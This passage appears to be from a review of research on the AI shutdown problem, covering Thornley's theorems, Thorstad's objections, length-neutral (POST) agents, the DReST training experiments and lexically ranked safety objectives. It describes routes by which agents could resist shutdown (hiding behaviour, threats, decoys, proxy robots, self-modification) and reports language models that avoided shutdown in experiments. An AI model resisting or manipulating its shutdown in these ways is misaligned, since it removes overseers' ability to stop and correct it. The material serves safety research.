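| Better Chances | Hardly, because sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it | Perhaps, at the cost of its usefulness |
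| Transitivity | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Option Set Independence | In principle, through utility indifference | Partly |
| Completeness | Possibly | Possibly |
| Patience | Yes, through lower rewards for later results | Only while manipulation costs more than the agent will pay |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes, through training | Only if the aversion is general and strong enough |

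An agent with Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence because its compensation for shutdown depends on the work it could otherwise have done. Suppose the best job available is worth 10. Shutdown then counts as 10, and the agent ranks it above a job worth 6. If the job worth 10 disappears, shutdown counts as only 6, and the agent becomes indifferent between shutdown and the job worth 6. Its ranking of the same two outcomes has changed because a third option is no longer available. Violating the condition lets the method escape the knife edge, but the two failures of utility indifference remain.

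Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes, though he calls his examination cursory. He proposes giving up Completeness so that an agent can have preferential gaps between short and long trajectories. The most obvious condition to drop, however, is the agent's indifference to its own attempts at manipulation, since developers could simply train it to dislike them.

### Training an aversion to manipulation

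The First Theorem does not apply to an agent that dislikes manipulating its shutdown button, because the agent no longer regards Prevent and Leave as equally good ways to reach the same result. The Third does not apply either, unless the numbers for each step already include that dislike. But the agent may still choose Prevent if it dislikes shutdown more than manipulation. Thornley accepts that such an aversion could be part of a solution but denies that developers could rely on it.

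He describes how developers might train the agent by putting it in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and giving it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, it reliably lets the person through. The developers now know that the agent avoids blocking the button in this way, but a capable agent would have many other methods. It could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, make threats, get other agents to block it, or build a decoy.

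Developers could also train against each of these. The agent might then learn a general aversion to manipulation, or a separate aversion to each method covered in training. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell which an agent has learned. If the aversions are separate, the agent could still use any new method, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would make significant sacrifices to find one.

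Part of the difficulty is that no simple formula separates manipulation from acceptable behaviour. Thornley gives the example of an agent that avoids an early shutdown by satisfying its user, which does not count as resistance, whereas avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user does. The difference depends partly on what people want, so even a rule only about the shutdown button involves some of the complexity that makes value loading hard.

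The agent's aversion to manipulation may also be too weak. Suppose the agent counts an act of manipulation as a loss of 100, and avoiding shutdown in training never gains it more than 50. It will leave the button alone in every test. If it finds an opportunity worth 5,000 after release that a shutdown would take away, the aversion will no longer stop it. The tests would have shown only that the aversion outweighed the gains available in them. A designer who could set the penalty directly, as Holtman does, would at least know its size.

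Thornley adds that training could also fail if developers reward the wrong behaviour, if the agent learns the wrong lesson from correct rewards, or if it begins working against its developers partway through training. He still thinks a reliable aversion is a good target, as a second line of defence behind an agent that always does what people want. He proposes simpler conditions on preferences, which he expects to be easier to train, as a third line of defence.

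### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Before the order, the dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once it hears the order, it prefers dropping the thing to eating it. Nobody could predict what the dog does after an order from the first preference alone.

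Thorstad examines arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so his requirement is narrower than Thornley's. He asks only that an agent obey shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, when its actions would lead to such a catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since we may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to do enormous harm.

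He then adds a stage to the shutdown-influencing state. Before the agent decides what to do about the button, a person may ask it to shut down. According to Thorstad, the request can affect the agent in two ways.

A shutdown request can change what the agent believes. A person who intervenes has probably noticed something wrong, so the agent should think a disaster more likely if it continues. Suppose continuing is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to disaster, while shutting down is worth 0. Before the request, the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, and continuing is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99. After the request, it raises the chance to 5 per cent, and continuing is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so it now prefers to shut down. The agent can meet all six of the First Theorem's conditions, in which case the theorem implies that it will help cause the button press.

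A request can also change what the agent prefers. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between a trajectory in which it honours a request and one in which it defies it. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even if it had no objection to touching the button before anyone asked it to stop.

Thorstad acknowledges that the argument about beliefs is the one behind the off-switch game. This argument, too, works only if the agent's own utility function gives weight to the harm that worries people.

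The argument about preferences does not address what an agent does before the request arrives. Suppose a dog would most like to eat something undisturbed, would next prefer to hear an order to drop it and obey, and would least like to hear the order and keep eating. It will obey every order it hears, but it has a reason to stay out of earshot. An agent with the same pattern of preferences could honour every shutdown request and still keep its users from seeing a reason to make one. Thorstad's own version of the problem forbids preventing requests, but his extra stage does not cover an agent that acts before people have decided whether to ask. An agent that wanted to know about possible disasters would welcome the request, but one that only dislikes disobedience would also need an aversion to interfering with requests, which developers would again have to train.

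### Whether a trained aversion answers Thorstad

Thornley's remarks on trained aversions appeared two years before this objection, and Thorstad discusses them but considers them insufficient. He argues that developers need to give an agent a special aversion to button manipulation only if it is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. In his view, Thornley's point does not imply that agents will care so little about people that they carry on towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

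This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorems to show that disaster is likely. The theorems don't establish how much future agents will care about human wishes, and Thornley doesn't estimate how often a trained aversion would fail. He claims that nobody could be confident it would hold. The criticism is compatible with that claim, because an agent may be likely to honour a request even if its developers can't make sure that it will.

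The worries about trained aversions also apply to the respect for human wishes that Thorstad relies on, because developers would have to train that too. An agent might learn to comply only with the kinds of request it met in training, or it might respect people's wishes only until something valuable enough was at stake. Thorstad partly answers the first worry when he responds to a different theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training places no limits on what an agent learns to value in situations it has not met. He argues that AI systems learn general features, so one that would not steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, but he concedes that their behaviour in unfamiliar situations is imperfect.

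His focus on catastrophes helps his case on weakness, because an agent with even a modest concern for people has a strong reason to stop if it believes that continuing could kill everyone. Its reason to stop is much weaker when the mistake is much smaller.

Experiments that Thorstad discusses partly support both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. Telling the models to comply lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, much as the argument from requests implies. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of cases, and in 2 per cent even when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly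 how they should shut down. None of these tasks involved significant harm, so they do not test Thorstad's claim about catastrophes.

People would mostly use a task-limited AI's off switch for mistakes far short of a catastrophe, such as painting the wrong car. A request to stop would then be evidence that continuing would cause only a small loss, and the AI might judge that finishing the job is worth more. Its builders would have to make it give weight to the request itself, and also keep it from evading future requests.

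## Agents with no preference about how long they run

In his 2025 paper, Thornley proposes giving up Completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

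### How preferential gaps avoid the knife edge

The fact-finding agent had 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. With complete preferences, it could lack a preference in at most 6 of them, but a POST-agent lacks one in all 36. The POST-agent prefers five facts to four when both runs are the same length, whether short or long. It has no preference between a short run with five facts and a long run with none, even if facts are added to the long run. The Second Theorem does not apply to this agent, because the theorem's proof uses Completeness to infer exact indifference from every lack of preference.

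Thornley defines preferences here by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. When a POST-agent can decide for certain how long it runs, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in a run of that length.

Thornley argues that a competent agent in the wider world never chooses between guaranteed lengths, so having no preference about length need not make it choose at random between accepting shutdown and resisting it. Resistance may fail, and people may let an agent continue even if it does not resist, so every action leaves some chance of every length. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give a positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if early shutdown is very likely in one and very unlikely in the other.

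One argument against assigning a probability of exactly zero to any run length is that no evidence could ever raise it, if the agent follows the usual rules for updating its beliefs. The agent would also accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing otherwise.

### From missing preferences to leaving the button alone

POST concerns trajectories, while agents in the world choose between lotteries. Thornley uses three further conditions to show that a POST-agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries:

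- **Negative Dominance.** The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the one to some possible trajectory of the other.
- **Acyclicity.** The agent's preferences never form a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases. In these, one option almost certainly leads to a trajectory the agent prefers, and never to one it likes less.

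If two lotteries have no length in common, a POST-agent has no preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other, so Negative Dominance implies that it has no preference between the lotteries. For lotteries that share some lengths but not all, Thornley constructs a circle. The table shows the money an agent earns for its user in three equally likely circumstances. For simplicity, an advantage in two of the three counts as a clear case.

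| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option earns more than the one below it in two circumstances. In the third, the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. F has the same advantage over A. The agent would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and so on to F, and F to A, which Acyclicity forbids. So the agent has no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Adding more circumstances extends the proof to stricter standards for what counts as a clear case.

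The next condition is that an agent with no preference between some outcomes prefers not to pay to shift probability between them. Thornley gives the example of a customer who will get a free ice cream, with a wheel deciding the flavour. The customer has no preference between the flavours, so if the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, the customer would keep the dollar. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this, since an agent would waste its user's money if it bribed a barista to make getting the right-hand cup more likely than getting an identical left-hand one.

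A POST-agent that meets this condition will not give anything up to shift probability between different lengths. Thornley calls this result Neutrality. More precisely, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, the agent reliably chooses X whenever X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one length.

### A decision with two possible lengths

In Thornley's main example, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. It recognises that people want to shut it down. Resisting would take time in which it could make one paperclip, but would greatly improve its chance of running for another step.

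| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it runs on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the agent shuts down early or runs on, so it allows shutdown. The chance of early shutdown doesn't affect its choice.

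Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will wish you had kept the money whether or not you end up in jail, so you should keep it. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley, answering a similar example about paying someone to protect a parked car, says such arguments fail because people would rather pay and avoid the harm than keep their money and suffer it. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference, since it does not prefer two paperclips in a long run to one in a short run. It makes no mistake by its own standards, although its choice may still leave its users worse off.

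When the agent has more than two options, Thornley assumes that it never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and that it chooses at random among the rest. Such an agent never resists shutdown if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for each length of time the agent might run and better for at least one.

Thornley expects that an agent that is neutral about how long it runs will almost never resist shutdown, because resistance uses resources that it could put toward its goals. A neutral agent might still manipulate the shutdown button in the shutdown-influencing states of his First Theorem, where doing so uses no resources. Developers can help by making resistance a greater disadvantage to the agent. Even a weak and patchy aversion to manipulation adds to that disadvantage, though it would be unreliable as the only safeguard.

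An agent can also block shutdown by accident. For example, it might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes providing several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Planning without regard to the odds of shutdown

Neutrality about run length does not settle every choice. An agent could earn its user $1 now, or make an investment that pays $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. The investment is worse if the agent shuts down before then and better if it keeps running, so neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases.

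To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out the utility it expects given each possible length, adds these amounts together, and chooses the option with the highest total:

total(X) = Σ u_l(X given length l).

Earning $1 now gives 1 + 1 = 2, while investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its action. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and meet the usual conditions for expected utility among lotteries of any one length. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with something it finds exactly as good that has the same chances of each length.

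The agent need not weight short and long runs equally. Developers can train it to treat an extra dollar in a short run as equivalent to, say, 50 cents in a long one. It then plans as though early shutdown had a fixed probability that its actions cannot change. Thornley considers this an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, in which the agent plans as though shutdown will never happen. A neutral agent still gives weight to the cases in which it shuts down early, so it can prepare for them if doing so serves its goals.

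The agent can still be reckless. Thornley describes one that can either work for $1 or steal $2. If it keeps running, it will earn another $100. Working carries a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, and stealing carries a 99 per cent chance. The expected earnings are $100 from working and $3 from stealing, but stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals.

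Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. In his view, developers need to get only POST right on the first attempt and can correct the agent's other goals afterwards. This helps when people notice the mistake and can repair the damage, but not when the agent does irreversible harm before it is shut down.

Like the indifferent agent that built an arm to press its button, a neutral agent may also manage the news. In one of Thornley's cases, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after good news. This makes good results a larger share of the long runs, raising the agent's expected earnings given a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the agent weights both run lengths equally, it builds the robot as long as doing so costs less than about 42 cents at the first step. This limit is half the gain because the agent pays the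 cost in short runs too. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive in practice. The agent would also use the cheapest method, which people could probably see.

### Tiny chances of surviving a shutdown order

Hudson objects that Thornley's approach does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of continuing past a shutdown command as guaranteed. This could happen in the investment example. If a shutdown order leaves the agent a one-in-a-million chance of continuing, the totals are still 2 and 3, so the agent gives up a dollar it would almost certainly have earned for three it will almost certainly never receive.

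"Guaranteed" is slightly too strong, since the agent gives the unlikely case a fixed weight alongside the likely one. Developers could reduce that weight, but because it does not change when a shutdown order arrives, the agent would then invest less even when nobody was about to shut it down.

Wasted effort after an order is a minor fault, but the problem is more serious if an agent would take continuing to run after resisting as evidence of its own power. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists and keeps running therefore expects to make ten paperclips at the next step instead of two. Resisting is now worth 0 + 10 = 10, compared with 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown, so an agent that counts both lengths equally resists.

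Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects to make eleven paperclips after surviving this way, it prefers the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of continuing to run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects agents to learn more from being allowed to continue after not resisting, since this would suggest that people will let them pursue their goals. These are reasonable predictions about what agents will believe, but they are not part of the proof, so Hudson is right that the design does not ensure obedience, even if the exceptions are harmless.

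### Training agents to vary their running time

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function meant to produce this pattern of preferences. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and shuts down after a fixed number of steps, unless it reaches a button that delays shutdown. It goes through the same grid many times. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

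reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and k is the number of available lengths. The variable a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in the current run, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has already made two long runs. A third perfect long run earns 0.9, while a perfect short run earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

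Two scores measure how well it has learned this:

Neutrality score = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l)

Usefulness score = Σ Pr(length l) × (coins expected given l) / (most coins possible given l)

The Neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses between run lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for one that chooses each half the time. The Usefulness score is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. For example, a grid might let the agent reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the delay button, or one worth 4 if it presses the button first.

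| Behaviour | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses, takes the 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Presses nine times in ten, takes the best coin | 0.47 | 1 |
| Presses half the time, takes the best coin | 1 | 1 |
| Presses half the time, always takes the 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Thornley and colleagues prove that any behaviour that maximises the DReST reward over a series of two or more runs gets the highest possible score on both measures. Their simple agents learned to score well on both, but they used a basic learning method and trained on a single grid, so the experiment could not show whether they would also score well in new situations.

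Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this with neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents on 976 grids using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids whose designs the agents had never seen. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written prompts. A typical prompt described two coins and a delay button and offered five courses of action.

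| System | Neutrality score in tests | Usefulness score in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 1.0 |

An agent with a Neutrality score of 0.75 chooses one length about 79 per cent of the time, if the split is the same in every grid. Thornley's argument requires the choice to be genuinely random, but it doesn't require a split closer to even. The grid agents scored higher on Usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice may have kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. An online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists the language models as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

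These results resolve a practical doubt about whether such an unusual reward would work with modern training methods. They are weaker evidence about shutdown itself. The agents directly controlled how long they ran, while Thornley's argument concerns agents that can only change the odds of being shut down. The language model made choices for a character in a grid described to it, and nobody tried to switch off the model. An experiment on Neutrality would have to let agents sacrifice something to make their own shutdown less likely and see whether they declined.

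### Whether others could exploit the agent

Omohundro's argument that agents should behave like expected utility maximisers rests on the threat of exploitation. A POST-agent does not have circular preferences, but its lack of preference between runs of different lengths seems to make it vulnerable too. Say it has a short run worth $2, and a trader offers it a long run worth $5 in exchange. It may accept, since it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers a short run worth $1 for the long one, and it may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with a worse short run than the one it started with.

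A common reply is that the agent can follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then refuse the second trade. Refusing does not leave it worse off by its own standards, because it does not prefer the $1 short run to the long run it already has. Thornley also replies that, outside training, his proposed agent chooses only between same-length lotteries, and Neutrality+ gives it complete preferences over those, so the trader could never offer it a certain short run in exchange for a certain long one.

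A different weakness remains. Neutral agents violate Independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of them an agent prefers. Thornley gives an example with these lotteries:

- **X** yields $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.8, or $6 and a long run with probability 0.2.
- **Y** yields $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.2, or $5 and a long run with probability 0.8.
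- **Z** yields $1 and a long run for certain.

The agent prefers X to Y because their short runs are equally good and X's long run is better by $1. Suppose a coin toss then decides whether the agent gets Z or the lottery it has chosen. If the run is long, the agent expects about $1.83 if it has chosen X and $2.78 if it has chosen Y, because choosing Y makes the good long runs a larger share of all long runs. It therefore chooses Y before the toss, but would want to switch to X if the toss ruled out Z.

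Somebody could profit by charging the agent for such changes of plan. The danger for shutdown is that the agent might respond by altering its preferences so that it sticks with Y, the lottery in which it is more likely to keep running. Thornley replies that changing its preferences would probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that a neutral agent would use the method that took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. He adds that the best change it could make would be close to shutting itself down unless it received the very best news, which would be fairly harmless.

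The exploitability objection therefore does not show that preferential gaps are unworkable. But Thornley's defence depends on self-modification being hard to do in secret with few resources, and that may change as agents become more capable. His paper also cites opposing work, including Johan Gustafsson's *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, so the wider dispute is still open.

### The price in performance

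Thorstad argues that POST-agency gives up too much performance for safety, which he calls a high "safety tax". In his example, a grid contains two coins, and a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a perfectly neutral one presses it only half the time. The Usefulness score doesn't reflect this difference, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer run.

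With invented values, where the short run always yields 2, the losses are:

| Coins in the long run | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 501 | 499 |

An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths can lose any number of coins, but never more than half. The example also has the agent choose between lengths that are certain, a kind of choice Thornley expects only in training. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the everyday idea of usefulness. They reject it as a measure because it rewards agents for preferring longer runs, and agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown.

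Thorstad's objection is stronger in Thornley's own example, where an agent chooses between working and stealing. The agent has only uncertain control over how long it runs, as it would in the real world, yet it still gives up expected earnings of $100 for $3. If the later earnings were $1,000, it would give up about $991 for $12. As the later earnings grow, the share it loses approaches 99 per cent. Retraining the agent not to steal would remove only this source of loss.

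Some of this loss is unavoidable if people want to decide when the agent stops, because an agent that would do anything to reach the larger reward would also resist shutdown. But the neutral agent also ignores acceptable reasons for people to keep it running. It will not make a small sacrifice to satisfy its user merely because a dissatisfied user would switch it off. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown if they are not neutral, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about how likely that is.

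### What the design offers a task-limited AI

POST-agency covers only part of corrigibility. It removes a reason to deceive people about shutdown, but the agent may still deceive them if doing so brings better results in runs of the same length. It gives the agent no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, because a repair would use resources and change only the chance of early shutdown. People can alter the agent's goals once they have shut it down, but nothing in the design makes it favor changes while it is running.

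An agent's neutrality carries over to only some of the systems it creates. Thornley notes that a neutral agent can easily copy itself, and that its copies would also be neutral. To create a capable agent that was not neutral, it would probably have to run its own training process, which people could watch for. This argument does not cover simpler machines. An agent that writes software for construction equipment has a reason to make the equipment stoppable only if the agent's goals count the harm the equipment would do after the agent had shut down.

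The coffee robot scored a hot coffee at 10, a lukewarm one at 9 and no coffee at 0, and it disabled its switch to avoid a one-in-five chance of a press. If disabling the switch still leaves a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, an expected utility maximiser disables it, because doing so has an expected score of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, compared with 0.8 × 10 = 8 for leaving it alone. A neutral robot scores 0 with either choice if it shuts down before delivering the coffee. If it doesn't shut down, it scores 10 by leaving the switch alone and 9 by disabling it. It therefore leaves the switch alone, without needing to know anything about its owner's values.

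A small task also limits the safety tax, because a robot that only has to fetch one coffee has no large later earnings to give up. The robot can still be reckless. If a short cut through a flower bed would keep the coffee slightly hotter, the robot takes it, even if its owner is certain to switch it off for doing so. The owner will be able to stop the robot, but perhaps not before it damages the flowers.

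## Agents that put shutdown before every other goal

Thornley's neutral agents leave the shutdown button alone because they will not give up anything to change how long they run. A designer could instead give obeying a shutdown order lexical priority over the agent's task. The agent would then compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only when they tie, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match.

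### Why a large reward is not enough

A hypothetical delivery robot scores 10 points for each parcel it delivers and 100 for obeying an order to shut down. If it ignores the order, it can deliver its remaining parcels.

| Parcels left | Score for obeying | Score for ignoring the order | Choice with these scores | Choice with a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Obey | Obey |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | Either | Obey |
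| 11 | 100 | 110 | Ignore | Obey |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | Ignore | Obey |

A reward of 1,000 for obedience would only raise the limit to 100 parcels. Holtman's safety layer has a similar limit, because a large enough bribe outweighs its penalty of 10,000. Under a strict ranking, no number of parcels makes up for disobedience.

Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one. Preferences that rank one goal strictly above another lack this property, so they are called non-Archimedean.

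### The assistance game with shutdown instructions

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe AI needs non-Archimedean preferences, uncertainty about what people want, and a way to represent incomplete preferences. They support their proof about uncertainty in the off-switch game with 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy human choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human, and they conclude that even a rough model of uncertainty is better than none.

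The proposed remedy for forced choices is to let people report that two options are incomparable. The robot can then score each option on each of the person's aims and prefer one only if it clearly beats the other. If the human is rational, no alternative beats deferring to them.

To cover shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues describe each action by two things: whether the robot shuts down, and what it does about its task. The human sends an instruction to shut down or stay on. The robot can keep to a default that follows the instruction, block its shutdown, cause its shutdown, or let the human choose among these. They set three conditions:

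1. If the human wants the robot to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown.
2. If the human wants it to stay on, it never causes a shutdown.
3. Preferences about the task do not depend on whether the robot shuts down, and preferences about shutdown do not depend on the task.

Condition 3 implies that the robot's utility is a sum of one value for shutdown and another for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first two conditions can then hold in every case only if the value of shutdown depends on the instruction. One way to arrange this is to add a bonus whenever the robot does as it was told:

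| Instruction | Utility if the robot stays on | Utility if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | task value + bonus | task value |
| Shut down | task value | task value + bonus |

Thorstad's dog, which drops what it has found once it is told to, has preferences of this kind.

A robot might not learn this pattern from human choices. If its training data leave out the instructions, it will learn to prefer whichever option people chose more often, and will seek or resist shutdown regardless of what they tell it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the bonus and letting the robot learn only the task values.

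A bonus for obedience has to exceed any task value the robot could gain by disobeying. These gains add up over many tasks, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because every obedient action would score infinity no matter how well it served the task. A strict ranking avoids both problems by scoring obedience and task value separately and comparing obedience first.

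Under this argument, a strict ranking is needed only if the possible gains from work are unlimited. If the best and worst results of a job differ by at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough in this game.

The game also begins after the human has decided what to tell the robot. The robot would earn the same obedience score by following either instruction, so if it could influence the human's decision, it would favor the instruction that was better for its task. A robot that could do more work by staying on would try to keep people from ordering a shutdown, as Thornley's First Theorem predicts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and with it the possibility that an agent accepts a loss now to manipulate its button later. They also leave open how to implement the ranking.

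### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several safety objectives above the task. The agent scores each action on five measures, in this order:

1. **Deference.** It scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses up to 1 for changing the chance that its off switch works.
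3. **Truthfulness.** It scores 1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 for changing how far a list of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task.** It scores between −B and B for its work.

The agent multiplies these scores by weights, α₁ to α₅, and adds them up. The weights are finite, but because every score has a limit, large enough gaps between the weights have the same effect as a strict ranking. Besides putting the weights in descending order, Nayebi requires that

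α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where c is the smallest impact penalty other than zero.

For example, if B is 10 and c is −0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet these conditions. Suppose the agent waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and does its task as badly as possible. It scores 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. The most it could score by acting without approval is −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, so it waits.

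Nayebi uses the same kind of comparison to show that replacing a lie with a true message always raises the score, as does replacing a high-impact choice with the lowest-impact one. In a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy is therefore to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, minimize impact, and only then pursue the task. This holds whatever the human and the agent each know. Nayebi's agent would wait even in the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, where a perfectly helpful AI sometimes bypassed the person.

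The truthfulness objective does not prevent all manipulation. Nayebi notes that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact objective to deal with this. If several true messages have equally little impact, the agent picks the one it expects to lead to the best task score, given how the human will probably respond. An agent with a badly specified task would therefore choose the true statements most likely to win approval for that task. The switch objective penalises the agent as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one.

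Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the human loses 2 even though the agent behaves perfectly. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, the conditions Carey and Everitt set for human control.

### Errors and longer jobs

A real system would have to learn these scores, and its planning would be imperfect. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most

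(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The three Δs are the margins by which safe choices beat unsafe ones. With the weights above, they are 1, 23 and 0.5, so the second bracket is about 3.04. Deference has a weight of 73, so if the agent misjudges its deference score by 0.01, its total is wrong by 0.73. The formula then gives 4 × 0.73 × 3.04, or about 8.9, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability can exceed 1. Other weights give a tighter limit, but a heavy weight always magnifies errors in the score it multiplies. The formula also uses the largest scoring error across all possible situations, which developers cannot find by testing a sample.

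The guarantee for several rounds requires an impatient agent. Let γ be the value of a reward one round later as a share of the same reward now. Each margin has to exceed

2 × (largest possible score in a round) × γ/(1 − γ).

According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist if γ is below a limit that is one third at most. But the order of the weights requires γ to be below one tenth, because the low-impact margin is always smaller than α₄, while the largest possible score is more than 4.5 times α₄. An agent this impatient would make few of the investments that Thornley considers necessary for useful work. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards, but does not prove that the ranking would still hold.

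Errors also matter more in longer jobs. Over T rounds, the limit on the chance of failure includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

If γ is one tenth, this comes to 11,111 after five rounds. The chance of failure is zero if the scores and planning are perfect, but even tiny errors soon make the guarantee useless.

Nayebi also claims to cover subagents, which the off-switch game leaves out, but the proof assumes that every agent the AI creates inherits all five objectives unchanged. It does not show that the AI would choose to build obedient machines or cover simpler software without such objectives, such as a crane's control program.

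### What nobody can check about a modified agent

An attacker might overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

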